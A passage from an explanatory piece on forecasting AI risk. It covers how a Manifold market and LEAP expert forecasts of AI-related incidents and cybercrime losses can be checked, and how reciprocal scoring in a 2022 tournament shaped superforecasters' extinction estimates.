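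Some existing forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. In October 2025, the Manifold market put the chance of an incident with a billion dollars of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 at 25%. The outcome will be only weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because a 25% chance is consistent with the incident happening or not. The LEAP experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026, at $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's total will be an early check, but LEAP defines the two futures by how AI progresses up to 2030, so it may not be clear before then which forecast applies.

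For questions that will take decades to resolve, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that people who scored well tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. But superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting each other's answers, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts. Reciprocal scoring can reward careful thought if careful people tend to reach the same answer, but it can't reveal an error they all share.
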